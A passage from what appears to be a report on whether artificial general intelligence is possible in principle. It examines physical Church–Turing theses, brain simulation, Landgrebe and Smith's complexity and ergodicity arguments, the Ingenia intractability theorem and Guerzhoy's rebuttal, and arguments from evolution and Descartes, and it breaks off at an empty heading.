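The original Church–Turing thesis can't support E3, because E3 needs a claim about physics and the thesis concerns what people can work out by following exact steps. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the thesis does nothing to support the view that mental capacities consist of computations.

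In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed what is now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object people can experiment on. A simulation is perfect if every possible experiment on it would give the same results, with the same probabilities, as the same experiment on the real system.

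Turing machines don't meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, and there are more such angles than finite inputs to a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means that a measurement can distinguish only finitely many of the system's states.

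Brains may well be systems of this kind. Deutsch cites a result from black hole physics that limits the number of distinguishable states inside any closed surface. For a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, his formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁶⁸ bits, which is finite but far beyond any computer's memory. He writes that whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better.

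Other physical versions of the thesis are also unproven. *Physical Computation*, by Copeland and Shagrir, discusses a proof by Turing's student Robin Gandy that any machine satisfying four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine, but the proof doesn't cover devices that violate one of the principles. In a 2019 article, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three physical forms of the thesis and say that nobody knows whether any of them is true. Penrose's undiscovered physics would be a counterexample if it existed. Deutsch accepted that such physics is logically possible and explained how an experiment could count against it. If someone built a device that supposedly identified every program that never stops, an ordinary computer could refute the claim by running a program the device had identified until it stopped.

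A Turing machine can compute every function that Deutsch's quantum computer can, but the quantum computer might be much faster. An ordinary computer may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe n interacting particles with two states each. If thinking depended on delicate quantum effects among hundreds of particles, simulating it might be impractical without quantum hardware. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation doubt that quantum computation explains the brain's unique abilities.

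The existence argument doesn't need a perfect simulation. If rounding errors led a simulation of Maud to choose tea when the real Maud chose coffee, it would have predicted her choice wrongly, but it would be no less intelligent than she is.

### What neural networks can represent

Supporters of AGI also appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians proved around 1989. Take any continuous function f of a number x, within a closed range such as 0 to 1, and any margin of error. The theorems guarantee that some network with one layer of k units between input and output computes a function

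g(x) = c₁σ(a₁x + b₁) + … + c_kσ(a_kx + b_k)

that stays within that margin of f across the whole range. Here a, b and c are adjustable numbers and σ is the function each unit applies to its total. The result also holds for many inputs and outputs, and σ can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

For example, a network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 by joining straight lines, with about one unit for each line. If k lines cover equal intervals, the largest error is 1/(4k²), which is 0.0025 for 10 lines and 0.000025 for 100. But the theorem guarantees nothing outside the range. If the last of the ten lines continues past 1, the network's answer at x = 2 is 2.9, while the correct answer is 4.

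If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, the universal approximation theorem implies that some neural network can come as close to it as anyone likes. The critics Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, accept that a network could represent such a function, but in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) they list three limits of the theorem. It doesn't show that training on finite data would find the right weights. It covers only a fixed range of inputs, whereas natural systems keep meeting new conditions. And it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate.

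Their point about training is correct and important. The worry about stability is easier to answer, because a function can take a person's past as one of its inputs. Someone who learns French will reply differently to "bonjour" afterwards, but a single fixed function could produce both replies if its input included everything she had heard so far. That input would be finite because a human life is finite.

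### Simulating thought and thinking

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would think. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address he gave around 1990, Searle (2002) says that computers can simulate brains in the same sense that they can simulate the weather. He calls this view weak AI and rejects strong AI, the view that having a mind is nothing more than having the right program.

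Searle's main argument against strong AI is the Chinese Room. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese following the steps of a program for answering questions in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by their shapes, which is all a program does, isn't enough to give them meaning.

E3 is false if "whatever a physical system does" includes every effect of the real system, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But the output of some activities is information, which a simulation can also produce. For example, a simulated accountant could fill in a real tax return. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues along these lines that an emulation of cognition can be real cognition.

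Searle could reply that the accountant still understands nothing. Even if that is true, it doesn't limit what the machine can do. If a simulation sends the same signals to a robot body as a brain would send to its muscles, it will produce the same words and movements whether or not it understands them. AGI requires a machine to do human tasks, so Searle's objection leaves it possible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth seems to think that a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues against conscious machines but calls today's AI systems "arguably already intelligent".

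In the same address, Searle also argued that nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, because computing isn't a physical property like mass. On the textbook definition, anything counts as a computer if an observer can match its states to 0s and 1s. He suggests that the wall behind him would then be running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its moving molecules has the same structure as the program. He concedes that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. This argument doesn't affect E3, which requires only that a computer can do what the brain does, even if the brain isn't one.

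### How far brain simulation has come

Nobody has yet reproduced the full behaviour of any animal by simulating its nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2024 a Chinese team simulated 136 of these neurons in detail and used them to steer a virtual worm towards food, but real worms also learn, mate and lay eggs.

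That same year, an international project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same rule. It adds up its incoming signals, lets the total fade over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The simulation left out hormones, hunger and learning, but when they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, it correctly predicted which neurons real flies need to start feeding.

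Larger simulations exist, but their wiring is less faithful to a real brain's. In late 2025 American and Japanese researchers ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. It relied on general data about mouse cells and connections, because nobody has mapped every connection in a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

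These projects are only modest evidence for E3. The fly simulation shows that a crude model of neurons can sometimes predict what a circuit does. But a wiring map alone isn't enough, since scientists have had the worm's for almost 40 years and still can't derive the animal's behaviour from it. Brain simulation is also only one possible route to AGI, so its slow start isn't evidence against machines that work differently.

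### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Landgrebe and Smith argued in a book first published in 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible, and their October 2026 paper defends that conclusion. They accept E1 and E2 and call themselves strict materialists. They deny that anyone can obtain the models a computer would need, but they don't claim that a brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

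- M1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
- M2. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
- M3. A computer can reproduce what a system does only by running an adequate model of it.
- M4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. In a complex system, energy flows in and out, the parts influence one another in ways that depend on context, and even the set of possible states changes over time. Their favourite example is conversation, where a remark can change what the other person wants to talk about, and so change the meaning of the next remark.

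The mathematical part of their case concerns ergodicity. Suppose x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive states of one system, and f is some quantity that depends on the state. The system is ergodic if, for every such quantity, the average over time approaches the average over all possible states, E[f]:

[f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n → E[f] as n grows

One person who keeps rolling a fair die will average about 3.5, and so will a large crowd in which everyone rolls once. We can therefore learn how fair dice behave by watching one for long enough. But in a non-ergodic system, one history can be a poor guide to the others.

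Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These multipliers average 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her original wealth. That is a loss of about 5% a round, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949. The table shows what happens to players who start with $100.

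| Rounds | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average.

A few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. A simpler case is a drawer with two coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The process isn't ergodic, because any one series of tosses is all heads or all tails, while the average over both coins is half heads. But anyone who knows what is in the drawer can predict every later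 toss after seeing one.

### When training data stop matching the world

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to argue that machine learning can't produce general intelligence. Training reduces a model's average error on the examples it has seen:

R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here f(x₁) is the model's answer to the first example, y₁ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. In practice, the model's expected error on future cases is what matters. The standard theory guarantees that this will be close to its error on the examples only if there are enough examples and future cases come from the same probability distribution as past ones. For example, a program trained to predict journey times from last year's traffic may do badly after a bridge closes.

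They argue that human life always produces conditions missing from the training data, so a low training error never guarantees good performance later. This inference confuses non-ergodicity with change over time, since the double-sided coins are non-ergodic even though their probabilities never change. But one can accept the conclusion without appealing to ergodicity, because the world clearly does change.

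A model may still work without a guarantee. The traffic program might have learned that drivers avoid closed roads, which would still be true after the bridge closed. Engineers can also let a program keep learning. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on text unlike anything in their training data, but the small program that learned adjective order handled "big wooden box", and AI systems have produced proofs that nobody had written before. A model's success on a new case depends on how far the patterns it has learned apply there, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't settle that.

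Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch accepts. They add that a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could measure all that. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would produce only one possible history, not a way of predicting an open environment.

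The last reply sets too high a standard for a simulation. Maud doesn't have a predictive model of everything that might happen to her either, and she lives only one history. If a simulation of her brain controlled a robot and responded to events as sensibly as she does, it would have general intelligence. The measurement problem is much more serious for copying a particular brain, but it matters for AGI only if a machine has to be such a copy.

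### What benchmarks can and can't show

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI systems' high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are weak evidence against their view because many of the scores are unreliable. One of their examples is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from the website GitHub. The best systems were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

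Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed tests lowered it by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith also compare these results with those on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. As they note, part of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder. Later models have scored much higher on SWE-bench Pro.

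They give similar reasons to distrust other tests. When researchers deleted wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what was missing, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. AI systems that grade other systems' answers tend to prefer longer ones. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be nearly 19 points too high on average.

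Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. But they acknowledge that benchmark failures don't prove that AGI is impossible. A faulty test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing, and models still make measurable progress on tests designed to prevent memorisation. The existence argument also doesn't depend on benchmarks.

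### Whether the model has to be perfect

In his reply to the 2022 book, Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead review the kinds of model that mathematicians know and argue that none fits a complex system. As Rapaport points out, they would also have to show that no other kind could exist. In their 2026 paper, they say they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics. Even if they are right, that would limit what humans can build without proving that the machine couldn't exist.

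Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. But human drivers have no such proof, and Rapaport thinks the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Human abilities also vary, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

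Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument has nothing to do with perfection. In their view, nobody can model even how a parrot handles a new situation, at any level of exactness. This makes M2 a much stronger claim, and one that is hard to reconcile with what they concede elsewhere. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, including language models that produce mostly correct grammar. They also count all of nature as complex, yet forecasters can usually predict tomorrow's weather. If a model is adequate when it is accurate enough for its purpose, M2 has to be shown separately for each purpose and can't be inferred from the general features of complex systems.

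Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes copying one particular thing from making another of the same type. Meteorologists may never be able to predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might be able to build something with human-level intelligence even if they can't copy a particular person's brain.

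A new brain develops without a specification of its 10²⁶ particles. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, and the rest of the brain's detail comes from growth and experience. In the essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues that because people have general intelligence and apes don't, the information for achieving it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This understates the task, since those differences work only in an animal that already has most of an ape's brain, and people also learn a great deal from one another. But it suggests that the instructions for producing a generally intelligent being are far shorter than a full description of one.

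### Whether the argument proves too much

A brain also has to learn from the past. It starts with genes that helped its ancestors survive and adds one person's experience, and neither is a sample of the future. If a mismatch between past and future were enough to rule out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond adequately to a new situation "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. But people are often less adaptable than that. A British tourist in Paris may look the wrong way before crossing the road, because she learned to cross roads where cars drive on the left. When people do cope with something new, they usually draw on years of experience with things that resemble it.

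Simon questions whether people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Few individuals can do much about a hurricane or a stock market crash, and computer models, despite their flaws, are arguably the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes. A machine can use these models too, and if they aren't good enough for people to cope, it doesn't have to do better to match them.

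As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that some physical process in the brain handles new situations. To answer the charge that their argument proves too much, they must name a difference between brains and machines that explains why only brains can do this. They say that brains are complex systems, while machines are logic systems. Simon doubts that the distinction is so clear. In the Game of Life, a program in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, patterns can grow and interact in very complicated ways. Neural network training is also non-ergodic, since it can settle into one of many solutions depending on where it started. He also mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living brain cells grown in the laboratory. Even if intelligence requires living tissue, engineers might be able to build an intelligent artefact from it.

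M3 is also doubtful, at least if it means that builders must understand what they build. Evolution produced brains without any mathematical model, and engineers train language models without writing down a theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the trained network is itself the model, and that training can't find one good enough for human intelligence. They add that no training data could capture practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most of what people do.

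The comparison with brains doesn't refute this last claim. It shows that a physical system can become generally intelligent from a limited inheritance and a single lifetime of experience. But an artificial network starts with a different structure and learns from different data, so it might need far more examples than anyone could collect, or more computation than any machine could perform.

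## Whether learning human-level intelligence from data is computationally intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human-level intelligence from data would take too much computation. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program with human-level intelligence could exist, but they deny that anyone could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. In their terms, this makes AGI possible in principle but infeasible. Under this report's definition, an unavoidable limit on computation would make AGI impossible in principle, at least through machine learning.

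### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. The researchers give her the easiest conditions they can, so anything too hard for her must also be too hard for real engineers.

- She can sample examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias.
- She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.
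- A program that behaves as people do certainly exists, and it fits in her computer's memory.
- The program may run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding it.
- Her method needs only a small chance of success, and the program has to be only slightly better than guessing.

Her examples come from a distribution that never changes, so Landgrebe and Smith's objection about shifting data doesn't arise.

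The researchers write each situation s as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. It must be at least ε(n) higher than the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like. Her method must find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

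Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and ten of them are human-like in each situation. Guessing then succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and both ε and δ are 1/n, Dr. Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 2% of the time, and her method has to find one in only 1 attempt out of 100.

The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning.

### From labelled strings to human behaviour

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random examples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

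- Perfect: a fast program of at most k bits gives the correct label every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to decide which case holds. In the chance case, a program's accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 100 and c is 1/2, the limit is about 50.1%.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, as a good cipher does. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling them apart is NP-hard. No fast method can do it reliably unless every problem in NP has a fast method, possibly one that uses random choices.

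Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. They suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the method many times and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on new examples and keep the most accurate.
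4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

For example, suppose that with 100-bit strings, each run has a 1% chance of finding a program that gives the right label 51% of the time. After 500 runs, the chance of having found at least one such program is over 99%. Testing a program on a million new examples measures its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is precise enough to distinguish 51% from 50.1%. In the chance case, no program short enough to qualify can pass the test.

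The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially, so the whole procedure is fast. But Hirahara's result rules out a fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance, so it also rules out a fast method for AI-by-Learning. This is the Ingenia Theorem.

### Existing systems as "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI companies can't be on an inevitable path to AGI, because that would require a tractable method of reaching it. They also infer that no existing system has solved the learning problem, because engineers built them all in a limited time, either by using a fast method or by stopping a slow one early. They call these systems "decoys", which seem human in casual use but fail rigorous tests.

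They add that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by building abilities such as language and reasoning separately. If building the parts and joining them were both tractable, building the whole would be too, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

The researchers' conclusion about existing systems is hard to reconcile with their low standard, which is only to beat chance by a certain margin. Suppose a behaviour is a reply of 100 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible replies. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them were sensible at some point in a conversation, random typing would have only a 10⁻⁹³ chance of producing one. A chatbot that replied sensibly one time in ten would easily beat chance by the required margin. The researchers cite tests in which AI systems make mistakes that people don't, but a system can make many such mistakes and still be far better than chance.

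Defenders of the theorem could answer that the systems will fail in longer and more complicated situations. The theorem describes what happens as the input size n grows without limit, so no test at a fixed size can refute it. For the same reason, it can't show that any particular system fails at the sizes people deal with. A number of steps that grows exponentially may stay small over a wide range of sizes. For example, a method that needs 2^(n/1000) steps needs only 1,024 when n is 10,000.

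Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They rely on the 2024 proof and add no new argument for applying it to people. The theorem doesn't support a timetable, because it doesn't give the number of steps needed to learn human behaviour.

They also object to psychologists who treat AI systems as theories of the mind. According to Radboud University, they compare these systems to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. This is a sensible warning for psychologists, but AGI only has to do what people can do. It doesn't have to explain how they do it, just as a tide table is useful to a sailor without explaining the tides.

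### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy published a rebuttal in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal where the proof had appeared. His main objection is that the proof replaces the distribution of human behaviour with an arbitrary one.

| | Building a human-like AI | Solving Perfect-vs-Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Something a person might face | A string of bits |
| Correct answer | Anything a person might do | One label, 0 or 1 |
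| Source of the examples | Human behaviour | Any distribution that keeps the promise |

The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. A method that fails to learn the labels of these strings could still be excellent at learning human behaviour. A proof that nobody can learn human-level intelligence from data would have to show that every fast method fails on human behaviour in particular.

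The substitution also undermines their claim that Dr. Ingenia has an easier job than real engineers. She has perfect data and a low pass mark, but she must also cope with every possible distribution, which makes her job harder. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". Proofs of NP-hardness often start from artificial problems, so this would be harmless if a human-like AI had to learn from arbitrary examples.

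According to the rebuttal, the same reasoning would make it intractable to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories such as breeds of dog. The photographs would be the situations, and people's labels would be the behaviours. If a proof could replace these with arbitrary strings and labels, no fast method could learn to label photographs even slightly better than chance. In the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, guessing is right 0.1% of the time, but the best neural networks are right about 90% of the time.

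The rebuttal compares the mistake to confusing two problems about logical formulas. The problem called SAT asks whether some combination of true and false for the basic claims makes a whole formula true. It is NP-hard. 2-SAT asks the same question about formulas built from conditions that mention at most two claims each, and a computer can solve it quickly. Suppose someone planning a dinner knows three things:

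- Anna or Ben is coming.
- Anna isn't coming, or Ben is.
- Ben isn't coming, or Carla is.

If Ben weren't coming, Anna would be, by the first condition, and then Ben would be too, by the second. That is a contradiction, so Ben is coming, and by the third condition so is Carla. Anna may or may not come.

A program can solve any 2-SAT problem by guessing whether one claim is true, following the consequences, and trying the opposite if it reaches a contradiction. It never has to reconsider a guess that caused no contradiction. With 1,000 claims it makes at most 2,000 guesses, while a truth table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines. The method no longer works when conditions involve three claims, because ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two.

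The proof that SAT is hard does not apply to 2-SAT, which is an easy special case of SAT. Learning human behaviour could similarly be an easy special case of learning in general.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, lists several ways of solving a particular case of a hard problem, such as exploiting a regularity in it or accepting an approximate answer. Protein folding, which also comes up in the online discussion *Complexity no bar to AI*, is an example. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that predicting the shape of a folded protein is NP-hard in simplified models. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many real proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. This was possible partly because natural proteins aren't arbitrary chains. Evolution has favoured ones that fold reliably.

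As a contributor to the other discussion points out, complexity theory can warn engineers that a method, such as naive calculation with a belief network, won't work on a large scale. The forum post's further suspicion that the theory is mostly irrelevant to AI is therefore too strong.

### No free lunch and inductive bias

A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions it uses to go beyond its examples. For example, a child who has seen three white swans may expect the next to be white, although those three are equally compatible with the next being black.

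The "no free lunch" theorems show that no bias is best for every possible task. Suppose each input is three bits long, so there are eight inputs, and two learners see the correct answers for all of them except 110 and 111. Every answer they see is the same as the input's first bit. A simple learner assumes that the pattern continues and answers 1 for both unseen inputs, while a contrary learner assumes that it stops and answers 0.

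| Correct answers for 110 and 111 | Simple learner's score | Contrary learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The learners, like all others, do equally well when averaged over every possibility. But if patterns in the world usually continue, the simple learner does better. *Computation complexity of AGI design* explains that real problems have structure, without which trying every solution in turn would be the only option.

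The Ingenia Theorem is harder to get around than the no-free-lunch theorems. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, fast program produces every label, so the world has structure. A preference for short programs isn't enough in this case, because the learner still has to find the right one among a huge number. A useful bias must therefore suit the task and lead the learner to a good program quickly.

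Many networks for classifying images have this kind of bias. They apply the same detectors at every position, so they don't have to learn to recognise cats separately in each part of the image. The same bias would be useless for learning a cipher, where shifting the input by one place might change the whole output.

Human behaviour also has patterns, even where it is irrational. If people's mistakes were random, the Linda problem wouldn't have produced the same error in one group of students after another. These patterns don't prove that human behaviour is easy to learn, but they make it a poor match for the arbitrary distributions in the proof.

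### Repairing the proof

Guerzhoy identifies two main barriers to repairing the proof. One is that the proof needs a mathematically precise definition of "human-like". If the definition is too broad, it will include distributions that have nothing to do with people, and the hard cases may all be among them. Nobody has a definition that captures human behaviour and excludes everything else.

The other barrier to proving intractability is inductive bias. Each learning system has its own biases, and whether it can learn human behaviour depends on how well those biases suit the task. A proof would have to show that no usable system has suitable biases.

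Someone might instead try to prove that a particular part of human behaviour is hard to learn. Such parts probably exist, but it is difficult to define one that is essential to human intelligence, learnable by people and provably unlearnable by machines. Suppose a clerk encrypts messages with a secret key. A learner who sees only the messages and their encrypted versions can't imitate her without breaking the cipher. But her colleagues can't imitate her either, and a machine with its own key could do the same job, so the example doesn't reveal a human ability that machines lack.

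Guerzhoy disputes only the proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning can produce human-level intelligence, or that a proof of intractability is impossible. Human behaviour might be too hard to learn from any feasible amount of data, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that it is.

### The "Infinite Choice Barrier"

In 2025 Max Schlereth published a claimed proof that AGI is impossible for any algorithm. His "Infinite Choice Barrier" states that for any program and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it always stays close to the best answer. But many programs may have a property even if no algorithm can always detect it. For instance, it is easy to write a program that only ever prints 0, though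 no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it does this. If the barrier were real, it would apply to people too, since nobody gives nearly perfect answers to every problem. Schlereth grants that people may be wrong but thinks they can escape a framework, as Einstein did when he gave up absolute time, while a machine is confined to the symbols it starts with. Yet Einstein explained relativity in German and mathematical notation, and a computer can also combine old symbols to express a new idea.

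### Evidence from children and evolution

Children learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia any learning method and accept that thinking is computation, so one possible method is to run a program that learns as a child's brain does. If children can learn human behaviour in a feasible time, so could that program, given similar experience and a fast enough computer.

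The comparison isn't exact, because children can ask questions and try things out, while Dr. Ingenia only receives examples. Nobody knows how to write the program, either. But the theorem is supposed to show that no fast method can exist, which is a much stronger claim than saying nobody has found one.

A child also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, so the difficult part might have been finding the right brain. But Guerzhoy's argument from evolution implies that this search was tractable too, unless P equals NP or evolution succeeded through an exponentially unlikely accident.

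In a 2019 poll, 88% of respondents believed that P and NP differ. But unless someone proves that the task evolution actually faced was intractable, nobody has to choose between giving up that belief and accepting such luck. Some members of van Rooij's group argued in 2020 that intractability affects evolutionary explanations as well as theories of how people think. Their work is a useful warning against assuming that evolution can solve any problem given enough time.

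Evolution can't have searched blindly through all possible brains. By one estimate, at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. Even if each had tested a different design, they could have covered every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, whereas a human genome has about 3 billion letters. So evolution must have exploited some structure in the problem, as selection does when it builds on small improvements, or been extraordinarily lucky.

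Luck is harder to dismiss as an explanation for human intelligence than it seems, because of a *selection effect*. Suppose the chance of human-level intelligence evolving on a planet like Earth is only 1 in 10⁶⁰. In a large enough universe, it would still evolve somewhere, and anyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had, as we do. We therefore can't infer from our existence alone whether our evolution was likely. Guerzhoy mentions this effect but still treats relying on an exponentially unlikely event as a serious weakness in an explanation. If the universe is vast enough, that weakness is much less serious than he suggests.

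The selection effect explains why observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, but it doesn't explain why octopuses became intelligent too. The ancestors of octopuses and humans separated more than 500 million years ago, and both lines later evolved large brains and the ability to solve problems. This suggests that at least part of the route to intelligence doesn't depend on extreme luck. The last part might, since no other animal has human-level language.

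More than 100 million children are born each year, and nearly all of them learn to speak. Luck in evolution doesn't explain why they learn so reliably. Learning with a human brain is clearly feasible, however unlikely that brain was to evolve. If the hard part was finding a suitable starting point, engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can study a brain that already works.

Evolution is less direct evidence about learning from human data, because there was no human behaviour to copy. Our ancestors' genes varied, and the variants that helped them survive and reproduce became more common. Engineers can use a similar process, and they can also start from what people have written and done.

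## Whether imperfect reasoners can build a better reasoner by trial and error

Evolution produced human brains without reasoning about how to build them. Argument C implies that people can't do anything similar with machines. Its premises are that people are poor reasoners (C1), that no builder can make a reasoner better than itself (C2), and that AGI would have to reason better than people do (C3). C3 is doubtful, since AGI only has to match people. Even if C3 is true, the argument fails if C2 is false.

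### Descartes and Lovelace

C2 resembles René Descartes's principle that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, which he stated in the third of his *Meditations* (1641). For example, he thought that only something at least as perfect as heat could make a cold object hot. He used the principle to argue that God exists, because a finite mind could not by itself have produced the idea of an infinite being. Applied to machines, the principle suggests that a machine's good reasoning must come from a maker who reasons at least as well.

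Critics whose objections Descartes published with his Meditations argued that lifeless things such as sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants. Descartes replied that animals have no reason and so have no perfection that lifeless things lack, or that if they do have one, it comes from some other source. Few biologists would accept this reply now, because people have reason and descend from creatures that had none.

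Descartes's defenders could also reply that the principle, as he worded it, concerns the *total* cause. The total cause of human intelligence includes billions of years in which some organisms survived and others didn't, and perhaps all that contains as much reality as a human mind. But a machine's builder is also only part of the machine's total cause, which includes everything the machine learns from. On this reading the principle might be true, but it doesn't imply C2.

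Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do is closer to C2. She also wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She still suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

Her remark is ambiguous, because people may know how to order a computer to produce a result or only how to order it to search for one. Someone who wants the shortest of 1,000 routes can tell a computer to measure them all without knowing which is shortest. The computer does only what it was told, but the person still learns which route is shortest.

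A recent version of the argument is that machines inherit their builders' faults. Rapaport quotes the journalist Alan Burdick, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems are "as flawed as we are, because we are behind all of it". Burdick's reason is that people choose the training data and unwittingly pass on their biases. People do pass on some faults this way, but a machine could inherit them and still reason better than its builders in other ways.

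### Three early replies

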